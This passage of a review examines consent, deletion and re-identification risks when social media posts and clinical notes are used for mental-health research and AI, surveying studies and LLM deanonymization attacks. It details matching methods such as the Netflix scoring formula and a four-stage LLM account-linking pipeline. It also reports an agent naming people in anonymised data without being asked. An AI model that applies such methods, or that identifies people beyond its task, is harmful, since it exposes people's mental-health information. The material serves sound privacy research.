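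Researchers argue that the risk to users is low if they take precautions. *#TreatmentResistantDepression*, a study approved by the University of Oxford, analysed tweets by 152 people. The team removed identifiers, paraphrased the tweets and searched Twitter for the paraphrases to check that they did not lead back to the originals. Guidance from the British Psychological Society treats Twitter as part of the public domain, where users can expect researchers to study them without consent. The team nevertheless decided that people who tweet in public do not give up their privacy. It also reported tweets that expressed suicidal thoughts to Twitter so that the users could receive crisis resources. This may have helped someone, but it meant intervening with people who did not know they were in a study.

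Research that uses posts without their writers' consent can still benefit the public. *Twitter Users’ Views on Mental Health Crisis Resolution Team Care* compared tweets about the teams that treat people at home during a mental health crisis with interviews and focus groups. The interview and focus group participants had given written consent, but the Twitter users had not, and according to the paper, public tweets required none. The tweets contained complaints that the conventional research had missed, perhaps because researchers who recruit through a service tend not to meet the people it has failed.

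This study also shows the limits of the defence. The researchers had ethics approval, recorded no usernames, paraphrased every tweet and tested the paraphrases in search engines. After publication, some social media users objected strongly that the work was intrusive and that the researchers should have asked. The researchers had followed the existing guidance, but it did not cover how the people they were studying would feel. In *Acceptability of Using Social Media Content in Mental Health Research*, Morant, Chilman and colleagues (2021) responded that they would not use a similar approach again without clear guidance on what a wider range of people find acceptable.

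### What people expect to happen to their posts

Researchers surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts in July 2016. They found that 61% had not known that researchers used tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But only 14% said they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, while 53% would agree and the rest said it depended on the study. People seem to object mostly to researchers not asking first.

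The answers also varied a great deal with the details:

| How researchers would use the tweets | Respondents who were uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| One tweet, analysed with millions of others | 21% |
| One tweet, analysed with a few dozen others | 47% |
| The person's entire Twitter history | 49% |
| One tweet, with public profile information such as location | 55% |
| A public tweet that the person had later deleted | 64% |
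| One tweet, without ever informing the person | 67% |

The respondents were mostly Americans who did small paid tasks online, and they were asked about tweets in general. A survey about posts on depression might well find more discomfort. Even so, the results in the table are a problem for people who build mental-health profiles from public posts, because they seldom inform the users. They also often want a user's whole history, since a single post reveals little about a person's health.

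A person's full posting history can also reveal things they never wrote. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) collected the available histories of 12,753 Reddit users, about 8.6 million posts and comments. Roughly half of the users came from ordinary communities on subjects such as cooking, books and travel. The researchers tried to predict which of these users would go on to post in a mental health community, using only their earlier activity.

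The C-index is the probability that a model correctly ranks two people by risk, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that used the words in the posts had a C-index of 0.763. A model that used only activity, such as how often people posted and in how many communities, had a C-index of 0.797. Someone who had written only about recipes and films could therefore still be rated high-risk.

The scores are not accurate enough to reveal much about one person. Only 12% of the ordinary users ever posted in a mental health community, and a threshold low enough to flag most of those who did so within a year also produced many false alarms. Posting there is not a diagnosis either. Ahmed and colleagues say they make no clinical inferences about individuals and report only aggregate results. But they suggest that a future monitoring system, with ethical safeguards and clinical oversight, might use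 such models to identify "high-priority users". Posting publicly in a cooking forum does not mean a person has agreed to be identified this way.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar. It scanned the tweets of the accounts a subscriber followed for certain words and phrases, without notifying the people who wrote them. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on how to offer support.

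Samaritans intended its Twitter-scanning service to help friends notice a cry for help. But people in Twitter's mental health community pointed out that bullies could sign up too, and that users who knew about the scanning might stop writing openly in a place where they had found support. Samaritans suspended the service after nine days, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

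In December 2014, the UK regulator, the ICO, wrote to the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans about its service that sent email alerts about people's tweets. The information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs later published the letter (*ICO*, 2015). Samaritans had argued that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The ICO disagreed. It found that people were unlikely to expect their words to trigger an email from a suicide-prevention charity, and that such an email carried a weight that the original tweet did not. It was also concerned about false alarms, since media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. It concluded that the service had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law of the time. It advised organisations not to collect people's information if they doubt whether those people would be comfortable with how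 it is used and cannot ask them.

Radar is an imperfect comparison for research because it singled out individuals and sent their tweets to people who knew them, whereas most academic papers report totals. It is more like a record derived from someone's posts, which also describes one person and pairs what they wrote with a judgement about their mental health. Researchers don't send that record to the person's friends, but anyone who traces it back to the person learns much the same information as Radar's recipients did.

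### How recent Reddit studies explain the lack of consent

Recent papers on mental health and Reddit usually include a short ethics statement. *r/ADHD* (2026) studied posts in a community for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. It explains that the research used public archives, involved no contact with anyone and collected no usernames or posting histories, so it did not count as human subjects research under US federal rules. It also accepts that people who discuss stigmatised health experiences under pseudonyms still have an interest in privacy.

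*Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) examines what Reddit users write about using AI for mental health support. It relies on the posts being public and having been collected under Reddit's terms of service. Ahmed and colleagues did not seek ethical approval, because their university's guidance did not require it for research without direct human interaction. Their reasoning is similar to that of the *r/ADHD* researchers, but they collected whole histories linked to usernames, which the *r/ADHD* researchers deliberately avoided.

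*Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among cybersecurity workers, acknowledges in its ethics statement that the researchers drew conclusions about the mental health of people who had never agreed to take part. In response, the researchers reported only patterns across groups, wrote composite examples instead of quoting anyone, and left one small community out of the comparisons because its 12 relevant posts might have identified an individual. They also advise against using the method in the workplace. Mankarious and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit users may not have given explicit consent for research on their posts.

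Most of these explanations establish that the researchers were allowed to proceed without asking, not that the people who wrote the posts would have agreed. The Twitter survey suggests that their agreement would depend on the study. The justification based on aggregate results also weakens as the data become more personal. For *MindTailor* (2026), researchers used a person's Reddit history to write a case formulation, a structured account of someone's difficulties and their likely causes. They acknowledge that people in the dataset may be re-identifiable, so they release it only to researchers who sign an agreement not to contact or identify anyone in it.

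### Friends and relatives

Nora can agree to share her own posts, but her posts are also about other people. If she writes that her sister has bipolar disorder, her profile contains a diagnosis for someone who never joined the study. Anyone who identifies Nora can usually also identify her sister and the former partner in her account of the break-up.

The Penn and Northwell teams dealt with part of this problem by leaving out what friends had written, but they kept what participants had written about other people. All of the 3S-YP interviewees refused to share data about friends, which suggests they saw the problem too.

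Records derived from posts can include information about the poster's relatives. Software that looks for self-reported diagnoses must distinguish "I was diagnosed" from "my brother was diagnosed", and Mankarious and colleagues mention this as a source of false matches. A relative's diagnosis is an error in that search, but a psychiatric record has a section for family history. Wan and colleagues' example record includes the diagnoses of both parents, so it describes the mental health of three people, none of whom was asked for consent.

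### Children and patients who are unwell

A study that recruits patients can check their ages. In 3S-YP, a parent or carer had to consent for anyone aged 13 to 15, and the young person then had to agree as well. Thirty-nine people joined this way. Parents were often helpful, but one interviewee's mother, who was the contact for the study, sometimes forgot to pass messages on. None of the interviewees was in the youngest age group, so it is not clear how 13-year-olds felt about a parent deciding with them.

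On Reddit, researchers usually do not know who is a child. Marchant notes that young people often misrepresent their age online to access restricted content. Researchers can exclude users who say they are 15, but not children who never mention their age, and an LLM that estimates age from hints will sometimes be wrong. Anyone who collects posts from a large mental health forum should probably assume that some of the writers are under 16 and that no parent knows their posts are being collected.

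Illness raises a similar difficulty for adults, because their ability to decide can come and go. The 3S-YP researchers assumed people could decide for themselves unless there was evidence otherwise. They did not approach patients in a psychiatric ward or detained under the Mental Health Act, and they told clinical teams whom they planned to contact so that a clinician could object. These rules protect people when they are most unwell, but also exclude some of the most severely ill patients from research that might benefit them.

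These assessments also apply only to the day someone is asked to consent. If Nora joins a study in September, when she is well, her archive will include whatever she wrote in the days before her admission in March. She may not remember writing it or want anyone to read it. A single consent form covers posts written in very different states of mind. Letting her look through the archive before she shares it would help, although few people will reread six years of posts. Researchers who use public posts have no opportunity to assess the person. Morant and colleagues point out that some of the people sharing experiences in these conversations are in vulnerable states.

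### Being asked at one's own clinic

Patients may also find it hard to refuse a request from the place that treats them. Nora might wonder whether saying no would make her seem difficult, or whether her psychiatrist will read what she posted about the clinic. The 3S-YP study partly separated recruitment from care. A clinician asked only whether a patient was willing to hear about studies, and a researcher later sent the invitation by text message. One interviewee liked this arrangement because it let them decide without anyone watching. In the Penn study, staff approached patients in person during an emergency visit.

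Yoo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023), in *Discussing Social Media During Psychotherapy Consultations*, interviewed 18 patients who had talked about their social media with a therapist. Most had few worries about privacy because they saw therapy as a safe place, but bringing social media into the session could worsen the imbalance of power between patient and therapist. These patients had raised the subject themselves, and the researchers recruited them through Reddit and classified advertisements. A patient whose clinic asks for a complete archive would have more reason to feel pressured to agree. The consent rates above don't show how many people agreed for that reason.

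### From research to commercial AI

Penn asked patients whether they would share their data with health researchers to build a research databank. The request did not describe a company using the same profiles to train a commercial therapy chatbot. Some patients might not mind that use, but their agreement to share data for research is not evidence that they would agree to it. In the Twitter survey, several people objected specifically to others profiting from what they had written.

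The line between research and business is often unclear. *MindSET* lists a company, Exaia Technologies, as an affiliation for three of its six authors, and offers its trained models and data to others on request. *r/ADHD* used posts obtained for non-commercial research and had a commercial model, GPT-5.4, label them. The paper notes that OpenAI's terms exclude such data from training by default. That exclusion matters a lot for psychiatric material, and the people who wrote the posts cannot check that it is applied.

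The clearest solution for a linked profile is to ask about commercial use separately, as 3S-YP did for each type of data. Researchers can't do this for public posts because there is no consent form to add the question to.

### What withdrawal and deletion can reach

Suppose Nora joins a study and later changes her mind. If the team still holds her raw files, it can use the linkage key to find and delete her archive and clinic record. But some teams destroy the key to make it harder for an attacker to identify participants, and then they may no longer be able to tell which entry to delete.

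Someone who never joined a study but whose posts were collected can delete them from Reddit, but that does not delete the copies. The *r/ADHD* researchers worked from an archive of Reddit distributed through a file-sharing service. They excluded posts that people had deleted before the archive copied them, and they checked that every post they paraphrased was still visible. Posts deleted after the archive was made could still be among the data they analysed. Of the Twitter respondents, 64% were uncomfortable with this use of deleted posts. Samaritans could delete all the data from Radar because it had run the service itself, but no single organisation can delete every copy of an archive that anyone may have downloaded.

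Nora might instead write to the researchers. Mankarious and colleagues replaced usernames and post numbers with random integers as far as they could, so they may not be able to look her up by username. They could search for the text of her posts, but she would have to tell them which posts were hers and so reveal who she is.

The next layer is the derived features, which in the Penn study were a row of 700 numbers for each patient. A team with a working key can delete a patient's row, but the rest of the analysis still reflects that patient's posts slightly, because everyone's posts together determined the topics and the choice of predictive words. With 999 patients, a team could rerun the analysis without that patient in a reasonable time. It could not change results it had already published, although an average over hundreds of people reveals little about any one of them.

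Once copies have been released, deletion depends on knowing who has them. *MindTailor* gives its data only to named researchers who promise not to pass it on, so each one could be asked to delete it. *Like a Therapist, But Not* shares post identifiers and labels but no text. Anyone who wants the text has to fetch it again, and deleted posts will be missing if they fetch it from Reddit. The labels remain, however, and so do any copies of the posts in other archives.

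A trained model is the hardest to change because it has no row for Nora that someone could delete. The influence of her data is spread across the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, mixed with the influence of everyone else's. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without her data. Retraining is quick for a small regression model but very expensive for an LLM, and it doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

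Removing a person's data takes more steps when records are derived from posts. Wan and colleagues simulated an average of about six conversations for each person whose posts became a record. If one of those people deletes their Reddit account, the record, the conversations and any model trained on them remain unchanged. To remove that person's data, someone would have to trace the account to the record, the record to its conversations, and the conversations to every model that used them. The person would also have to know that the record existed.

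## Tracing posts back to their authors

To have her data removed, Nora would have to trace it from her Reddit account to the record. An outsider can trace it from the record back to her account, sometimes with only a search engine. If a paper quotes a sentence she posted, a reader with no technical skill or access to the study's data can search for the sentence, open the original post and read everything else under her username. Publishing people's original words creates the same risk for patients who agreed to a linked profile and for strangers whose posts became records.

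### Searching for a quotation

Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don’t quote me*, measured how often research papers make it possible to trace tweets to their authors. They reviewed 112 population health papers, published in 2015 and 2016, that had analysed Twitter content. Eighty-one (72%) quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quotations, they found at least one tweet's author for 68 of the 81 papers (84%). The share of individual tweets that led to an author may be lower, because the 84% is a share of papers. Twenty-three of the 112 papers (21%) printed a username, which made a search unnecessary. Only one of the 112 reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

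Twitter's rules allowed researchers to quote tweets. The standards of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors are stricter and permit identifying details only if they are scientifically essential and the person agrees in writing. Ayers and colleagues argue that the quotations in the papers they reviewed were not scientifically essential, because every paper drew conclusions about populations and exposing one person did nothing to support those conclusions.

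Many researchers reword posts to try to prevent them from being traced. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested how well this works in 22 reports that used Reddit posts. Three quoted posts word for word without usernames, and 19 claimed to have reworded them. Reagle took phrases of more than ten words and looked for the original posts with Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, a site that searched Pushshift, an independent copy of Reddit. He located sources for all three reports with verbatim quotations and for 11 of the 19 with reworded ones.

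Rewording looks more protective when phrases are counted instead of reports. Reagle's results add up to 38 of 41 verbatim phrases traced (93%) and about 53 of 135 reworded ones (39%). He searched by hand and decided for himself how many results to read, so another person might have found more or fewer. He traced phrases only as far as the Reddit account and did not try to identify its owner.

Some of the rewording was minimal. One report had added a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase, and another had changed only the punctuation. A team that Reagle interviewed had added and removed quotations while revising its paper, and its members had probably each assumed that someone else was doing the paraphrasing. Other researchers reworded well but included context that identified the source. None of the three search services could find the reworded phrases from one report, but it printed the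 titles of the discussions they came from, and Reagle found all five posts there.

Disguises worked best when researchers rephrased heavily, drew on many communities or tested their wording. One group had worked with over a million posts from more than a dozen communities, and Reagle could not find the source of any of its 11 phrases. For its analysis, the group had also replaced everyday descriptions with medical terms, such as "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", and this seems to have hidden the sources too. An LLM that turns posts into a psychiatric record makes similar substitutions, so a search for the record's wording may well fail even when every fact in it is true.

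Testing reworded posts helps only if the test is as thorough as a real search. One researcher in Reagle's sample kept rewording until Google no longer found the originals, but Reagle searched more narrowly and still located 12 of the 17. The Oxford team checked its paraphrases of tweets about treatment-resistant depression against Twitter's search, which was sensible, but such a check covers only the search tools used and the day of the check.

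### Why deleting a post may not help

People often reconsider what they have posted and delete it. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, sampled posts from March 2022 and checked them that August. Users had deleted 32.4% of the posts in communities about mental health, addiction and similar subjects, compared with 20% in communities about technology. In three large advice communities, they had deleted about half, mostly within a day or a week of posting.

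Archives such as Pushshift collected posts soon after they appeared, often within a day. If Nora deleted a post the next week, Pushshift still had it unless she knew about the archive and asked for the post to be removed. At one point, the backlog of such requests was more than a year long. In the 2022 study, Reagle found phrases from deleted posts in four of the 22 reports. Copies can also survive on Reddit. In one of the advice communities, moderation software immediately reposts each submission as a comment. If the author deletes the original, the comment stays up without their username.

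Research papers also archive the posts they quote, and researchers cannot withdraw a quotation from every copy that readers have downloaded. Ayers and colleagues point out that publication takes control away from the person who posted.

Reagle also interviewed 30 Reddit users who had deleted posts. Most were not very worried about copies elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to their other activity or their identity. That seems reasonable if search is the only danger, but less so if software can connect a person's accounts by what they write.

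### What has changed since those tests

The older percentages no longer describe what a reader would find. The Twitter papers appeared before the site became X and began requiring people to log in to search it. On Reddit, the biggest change is to the archive that was most useful in Reagle's test, where RedditSearch found 52% of the reworded sources, compared with 32% for Google and 11% for Reddit's own search. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) describes how the archive, Pushshift, closed to the public in 2023 after a dispute with Reddit, then reopened only for moderators, who can see data from their own communities. Reddit now also prohibits others from distributing deleted content.

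In August 2025 Reddit began to block the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, from copying anything on Reddit except the homepage (Willison, 2025, *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*). Reddit's main complaint was that AI firms were using the archive to get around its rules, but according to SiliconANGLE (2025) it also objected to the archive keeping posts that users had deleted. Two months earlier, Reddit had started to let people hide their posts and comments from their profile page. Profiles still show everything by default, according to heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile*. The setting makes it harder for a reader who has found one of Nora's posts to browse the rest, but the posts are still visible in the communities where she wrote them.

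Other changes help the searcher. In April 2022, after Reagle had collected his results, Reddit extended its search to comments and made it less literal, so it may now find reworded phrases that it missed before. The old archives still exist. Lermen and colleagues built their 2026 Reddit experiments from collections of comments that anyone could download. Arctic Shift, a newer public archive, accepts removal requests and links to the forms for other archives, but Nora would have to find every archive and send each one a separate request.

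A casual reader who has only a phrase from a deleted post is therefore probably less able to trace its author than in 2022. Someone willing to download an archive has lost much less of that ability, particularly for older posts. Baker and Kadiyala say the restrictions have also made it practically impossible to reproduce many earlier studies.

### The Netflix attack

An attacker who has no phrase to search for can still link two accounts by matching their owners' habits or history. The easiest clue is a repeated name. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of profiling by LLMs, notes that many people use the same or similar nicknames and profile pictures on several platforms. People who avoid this can still reveal who they are through what they post, as an experiment with film ratings showed before LLMs existed.

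In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered outside programmers a one-million-dollar prize for improving its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the date of each rating. It told subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably pick those ratings out of the data.

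Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their attacker knows a few films that someone has watched, perhaps from a chat at work, and roughly when and how the person rated them. The software compares this knowledge with every record in the dataset. For each film, it measures how close the rating and the date are, and multiplies the result by a weight:

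weight of a film = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

A film that 100 subscribers have rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 have rated. Adding up the weighted results gives each record a score. The software then checks how far the best record stands out:

(best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores

If the result is below 1.5, the software reports no match. This rule matters because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the target might not be in the data. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the attack again, the software usually reported no match.

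The attack could single out 99% of the records using eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks. It could still single out 68% using two ratings and dates accurate to within three days. The method works because few people have similar records across thousands of films. Most subscribers had no close match in the dataset, even when the comparison ignored ratings and dates.

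Those figures assume that the attacker already has accurate information about the target. To test whether public information would be enough, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the ratings of a few dozen people on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many users rate films under their real names. They found two very strong matches. In one, the best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next, whereas for nearly all the other IMDb users the gap was no more than two. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the researchers call them a proof of concept, not an estimate of how many people an attacker could identify.

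Those two people's Netflix records also contained ratings they had never made public, from which Narayanan and Shmatikov could guess at their politics and religion. The damage is hard to undo, because if one of them opened an account under a new name and mentioned a few of the same films, anyone with the dataset could connect the new account to the old identity.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with LLM agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out a task in several steps. The agents received general instructions and no specially designed formula. With two imprecise ratings and 1,000 candidate records, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method in its stricter setting. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, so not every model did better than the 2008 method. With eight ratings,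 all of them were right at least 97% of the time. The pool of records was far smaller than Netflix's, so these percentages are not comparable with the original 68%.

Ko and colleagues then tested search histories, which are less structured than ratings. They used customers' searches that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 with the names removed. The researchers chose 40 long histories that repeatedly mentioned particular places, jobs or unusual interests, and excluded those in which people had searched for their own names. For ten of the 40, an agent with web access proposed an identity that the researchers could support with public evidence. This rate can't be generalized to all search histories, because the researchers had picked promising ones. Still, none of the clues was identifying by itself, and naming the person behind a history also links that name to any searches about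 illness or debt.

The same researchers found that an agent may identify someone without being asked. They tested Claude 4.5 on 20 benchmark cases that each paired anonymised data with a second source and asked only for ordinary analysis. In 16 of them, it linked the two sources and named the right person. A mental-health researcher who gives an agent patients' posts along with other data could get back a name they didn't ask for.

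### Matching accounts from ordinary posts

To match people without a ready-made table like Netflix's, Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages.

In the first stage, extraction, an LLM reads everything an account has posted and lists the details that could distinguish its owner. For Nora, the list might include veterinary nursing, Leeds, greyhounds and night shifts. In the second stage, search, software converts each list into a string of numbers, called an embedding, so that lists with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then picks the candidates whose numbers are closest to Nora's. In the third stage, reasoning, an LLM compares these candidates with her in more detail and chooses one or none. In the last stage, calibration, the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold. A higher threshold gives better precision and lower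 recall.

Lermen and colleagues also let an LLM agent search the open web without this fixed sequence. The agent identified 67% of the 338 Hacker News users mentioned earlier, at 90% precision and for $1 to $4 per person. It identified a smaller share of two small groups of Reddit users: 13 of 25 who posted about academic life, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, at 90% precision. Many in the career group had written only about software jobs in general, which left little to identify them by once the researchers had removed direct identifiers.

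For larger tests they used the four stages and compared them with an adaptation of the Netflix attack. The table shows recall.

| Task | Candidates | Netflix-style attack, 99% precision | LLM attack, 99% precision | LLM attack, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
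| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The first task is to find a named person's pseudonymous account. An employer could do this with a job applicant's LinkedIn profile. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage. Search alone reached a recall of only 4.4% at 99% precision, because the right account was often on the shortlist but not at the top, and the similarity scores did not reliably separate correct matches from incorrect ones.

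Lermen and colleagues made the second task deliberately hard by using only each person's opinions about films. Almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the attack identified 3.1% of those users, but 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places. The low overall figure is therefore little reassurance for people in mental-health datasets, whose records often draw on years of posts about every part of their lives.

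In the third task, the researchers split each person's comments into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, as if the person had given up one account and opened another. But each part had at least 100 comments, so the result does not apply to a throwaway account opened to ask one question about medication.

### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users. In both the LinkedIn task and the web-search test, the users had linked their own accounts and were probably easier to identify than people who hide their identity. The two Reddit tasks avoid this bias but introduce another, because they match two halves of one account, which the same person wrote in the same role. Someone with a separate account for discussing depression may write quite differently there.

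They argue that precision should carry over better than recall, because a careful attacker who sees too little evidence will not guess. This is plausible, but for ethical reasons they did not test it on pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News accounts. The only truly pseudonymous people they tried to identify were participants in a set of redacted interviews. The LLMs may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training, although more reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memory was not the whole explanation. On the other hand, the tests used models from 2025, and an attacker today would have stronger ones.

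Recall falls slowly as the candidate pool grows. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates, though Lermen and colleagues did not test a pool that large.

Whether the person is in the pool at all can matter much more. In all the results in the table, every target had a match among the candidates. Real attackers often cannot count on that, and their precision then depends on the share of targets who do have a match, π:

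precision = π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here R is recall, W is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker names the wrong person, and F is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names anyone.

Suppose a company tries to match 10,000 pseudonymous accounts to a list of named people. It correctly identifies 45% of the account owners who are on the list, and it makes a wrong guess for 1% of accounts, whether or not the owner is on the list. These rates are invented.

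| Account owners on the list | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100%) | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 100 (1%) | 45 | 100 | 31% |

The company's method is equally good in every row, but more than two-thirds of its identifications in the last row are wrong.

The company could raise its threshold and make fewer guesses. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their attack on the split Reddit histories would still have a recall of about 9% at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because that precision would require the attack to wrongly name someone for only about one in a million targets without a match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such targets. A single wrong guess among them would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%. The researchers acknowledge that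 the measure is unstable when matches are so rare.

The likelihood of a match depends on how the data was produced. The person behind a post-derived record certainly had an account on the source site, so an attacker with an archive from the same period can expect to find that account in it, unless the person deleted the posts before the archive copied them. Linked profiles come from a limited group of volunteers, so most people an attacker might look up will not be among them. But this protects Nora only from someone who does not know whether she took part. A colleague who has heard her mention the study already knows that one of the profiles is hers.

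## Identifying patients from notes, interviews and conversations

That colleague could recognise Nora from the clinical half of her profile alone, even if the clinic's software had removed her name, address, record number and exact dates from her admission note. The note would still describe a veterinary nurse in her thirties who works nights, stopped sleeping after a break-up and worried about who would feed her greyhounds.

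The usual lists of identifiers omit occupations, family structure and life events. The best-known list, in the Safe Harbor rule of the US health privacy law HIPAA, has 18 categories, such as names, telephone numbers and record numbers. It also omits diagnoses, although a rare diagnosis can narrow the pool of possible patients more than a postcode does. A condition found in one person in 100,000 would affect about eight people in a city the size of Leeds.

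Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Paradox of De-identification* why redacted notes still reveal so much about a patient. Who a person is affects their address, medical history and hobbies, so the details left in a note still give information about those deleted. In their example, the patient's date of birth and postcode have been removed from a note, but it still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

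One study applied Philter, a widely used redaction program, to 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. A small language model then predicted which borough each patient lived in. Its AUC was 0.59 from the diagnosis alone, only a little better than chance, compared with 0.78 from the whole redacted note and 0.83 from the original note. Most of the information about where patients lived was therefore in text that Philter is designed to leave in place.

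### Matching redacted notes to patients

In an early study, *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) measured how often software can match a redacted note to its patient. They used notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and a table of the patients' details, such as date of birth, sex, address and record number. They trained two neural networks to turn the redacted notes and the table's rows into embeddings, bringing each note's embedding closer to the right patient's. Given a new note, the software chose the patient whose embedding was closest.

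With almost nothing masked, the matching software chose the correct patient about 90% of the time. The best of three redaction programs cut this to about 40% by masking 5% of the text. When Morris and colleagues masked everything that program had flagged, which was more than 20% of the text, the matching software still identified 9% of patients in a database of several thousand. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes came from quasi-identifiers. For example, only one patient in the database had a particular combination of age, sex and home city. Some of the other matches may have come from identifiers that the redaction program missed, so the 9% may partly reflect its errors.

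The attacker in this test already held the hospital's table of patients, so the result indicates what an insider or the buyer of a stolen database could do. A stranger with only the notes could not have run the attack. The attacker also needed tens of thousands of other notes, redacted by the same program, for training. Morris and colleagues also chose notes that were rich in identifying details. When they took the first note on file for each patient instead, an early version of their software identified only 5% of patients. On the other hand, their networks were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest models of the time.

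Jiang and colleagues also tried to identify individual patients. Their model used each redacted note to predict the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They then chose a patient at random from those who matched the predictions. At best, this gave a 0.34% chance of finding the right patient, about 37 times the chance from always guessing the most common values.

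The design of the test kept the risk down to 0.34%. The six details have 5,760 possible combinations, so if the 170,283 patients were spread evenly across them, an attacker who predicted all six correctly would still be left with about 30 people. The test assumed the attacker would then choose at random, but a real attacker would use other details in the note, such as a mention of greyhounds, to narrow the choice. Jiang and colleagues call their estimate conservative for this reason, although they also gave their attacker a complete list of patients, which most attackers would lack. The attacker in *DIRI* could compare notes with exact birth dates and addresses, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

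Experiments on court judgments show that the success of re-identification depends heavily on what information the attacker already has. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) used an LLM to fill in the masked details of 127 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Their best version recovered 15% of the details exactly when it had general background material, such as legal reports and case summaries, and 57% when it could consult the original judgments.

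Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, used the larger collection from which those judgments come and counted the candidates that an attacker could not rule out with 95% confidence. Typically, all 1,268 cases remained candidates if the attacker had only basic facts about each one, but only one remained if the attacker had keywords from each case. The redacted documents were the same both times, so a hospital cannot assess a note's risk without considering who might read it and what other information that person might have.

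Researchers have also begun to measure re-identification risk by counting how many patients fit a description. *PrivMeSA* (2026) concerns AI agents that exchange messages about people in an emergency department. An LLM extracts details from the messages, such as vital signs, the main complaint and how the patient arrived. Software then counts how many of the 205,504 patients in a registry had a visit that fits those details. Ten or fewer matches are treated as a re-identification risk. This threshold comes from the US agency that runs Medicare, which does not publish counts below 11.

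### Anthropic's interview transcripts

An attacker without a hospital database can still search the web. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published 1,250 interviews conducted by an AI interviewer about how professionals use AI at work. The participants, 125 of whom were scientists, were not patients, but the transcripts are long, personal and partly redacted, like clinical interviews. Several researchers have tried to identify the participants.

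Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used an LLM to pick out the 24 interviewed scientists who seemed to mention published work. An LLM with web search then looked for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

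The interview format made re-identification easier. The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, and in several cases its follow-up questions drew out further details that together made the project easy to recognise. A psychiatric interview works in much the same way, since a clinician who hears about a break-up will ask when it happened and what changed afterwards.

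Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the same transcripts, all from scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or abstained in the other 22 cases. Two of the 11 names clashed with details in the transcript, leaving nine apparent matches and a precision of 82%. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) then searched all 1,250 transcripts. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, because a model's web searches differ from run to run. They accepted matches for 43 transcripts (3.4%), with a higher rate among scientists than among the other participants.

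Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check these matches, because the participants' names are not public. Li relied on personal judgement, as did Lermen and colleagues. Wen and Li relied on repetition, which filters out lucky guesses but not a mistake a model makes every time. The number of real matches may grow, since some scientists described work they had not yet published.

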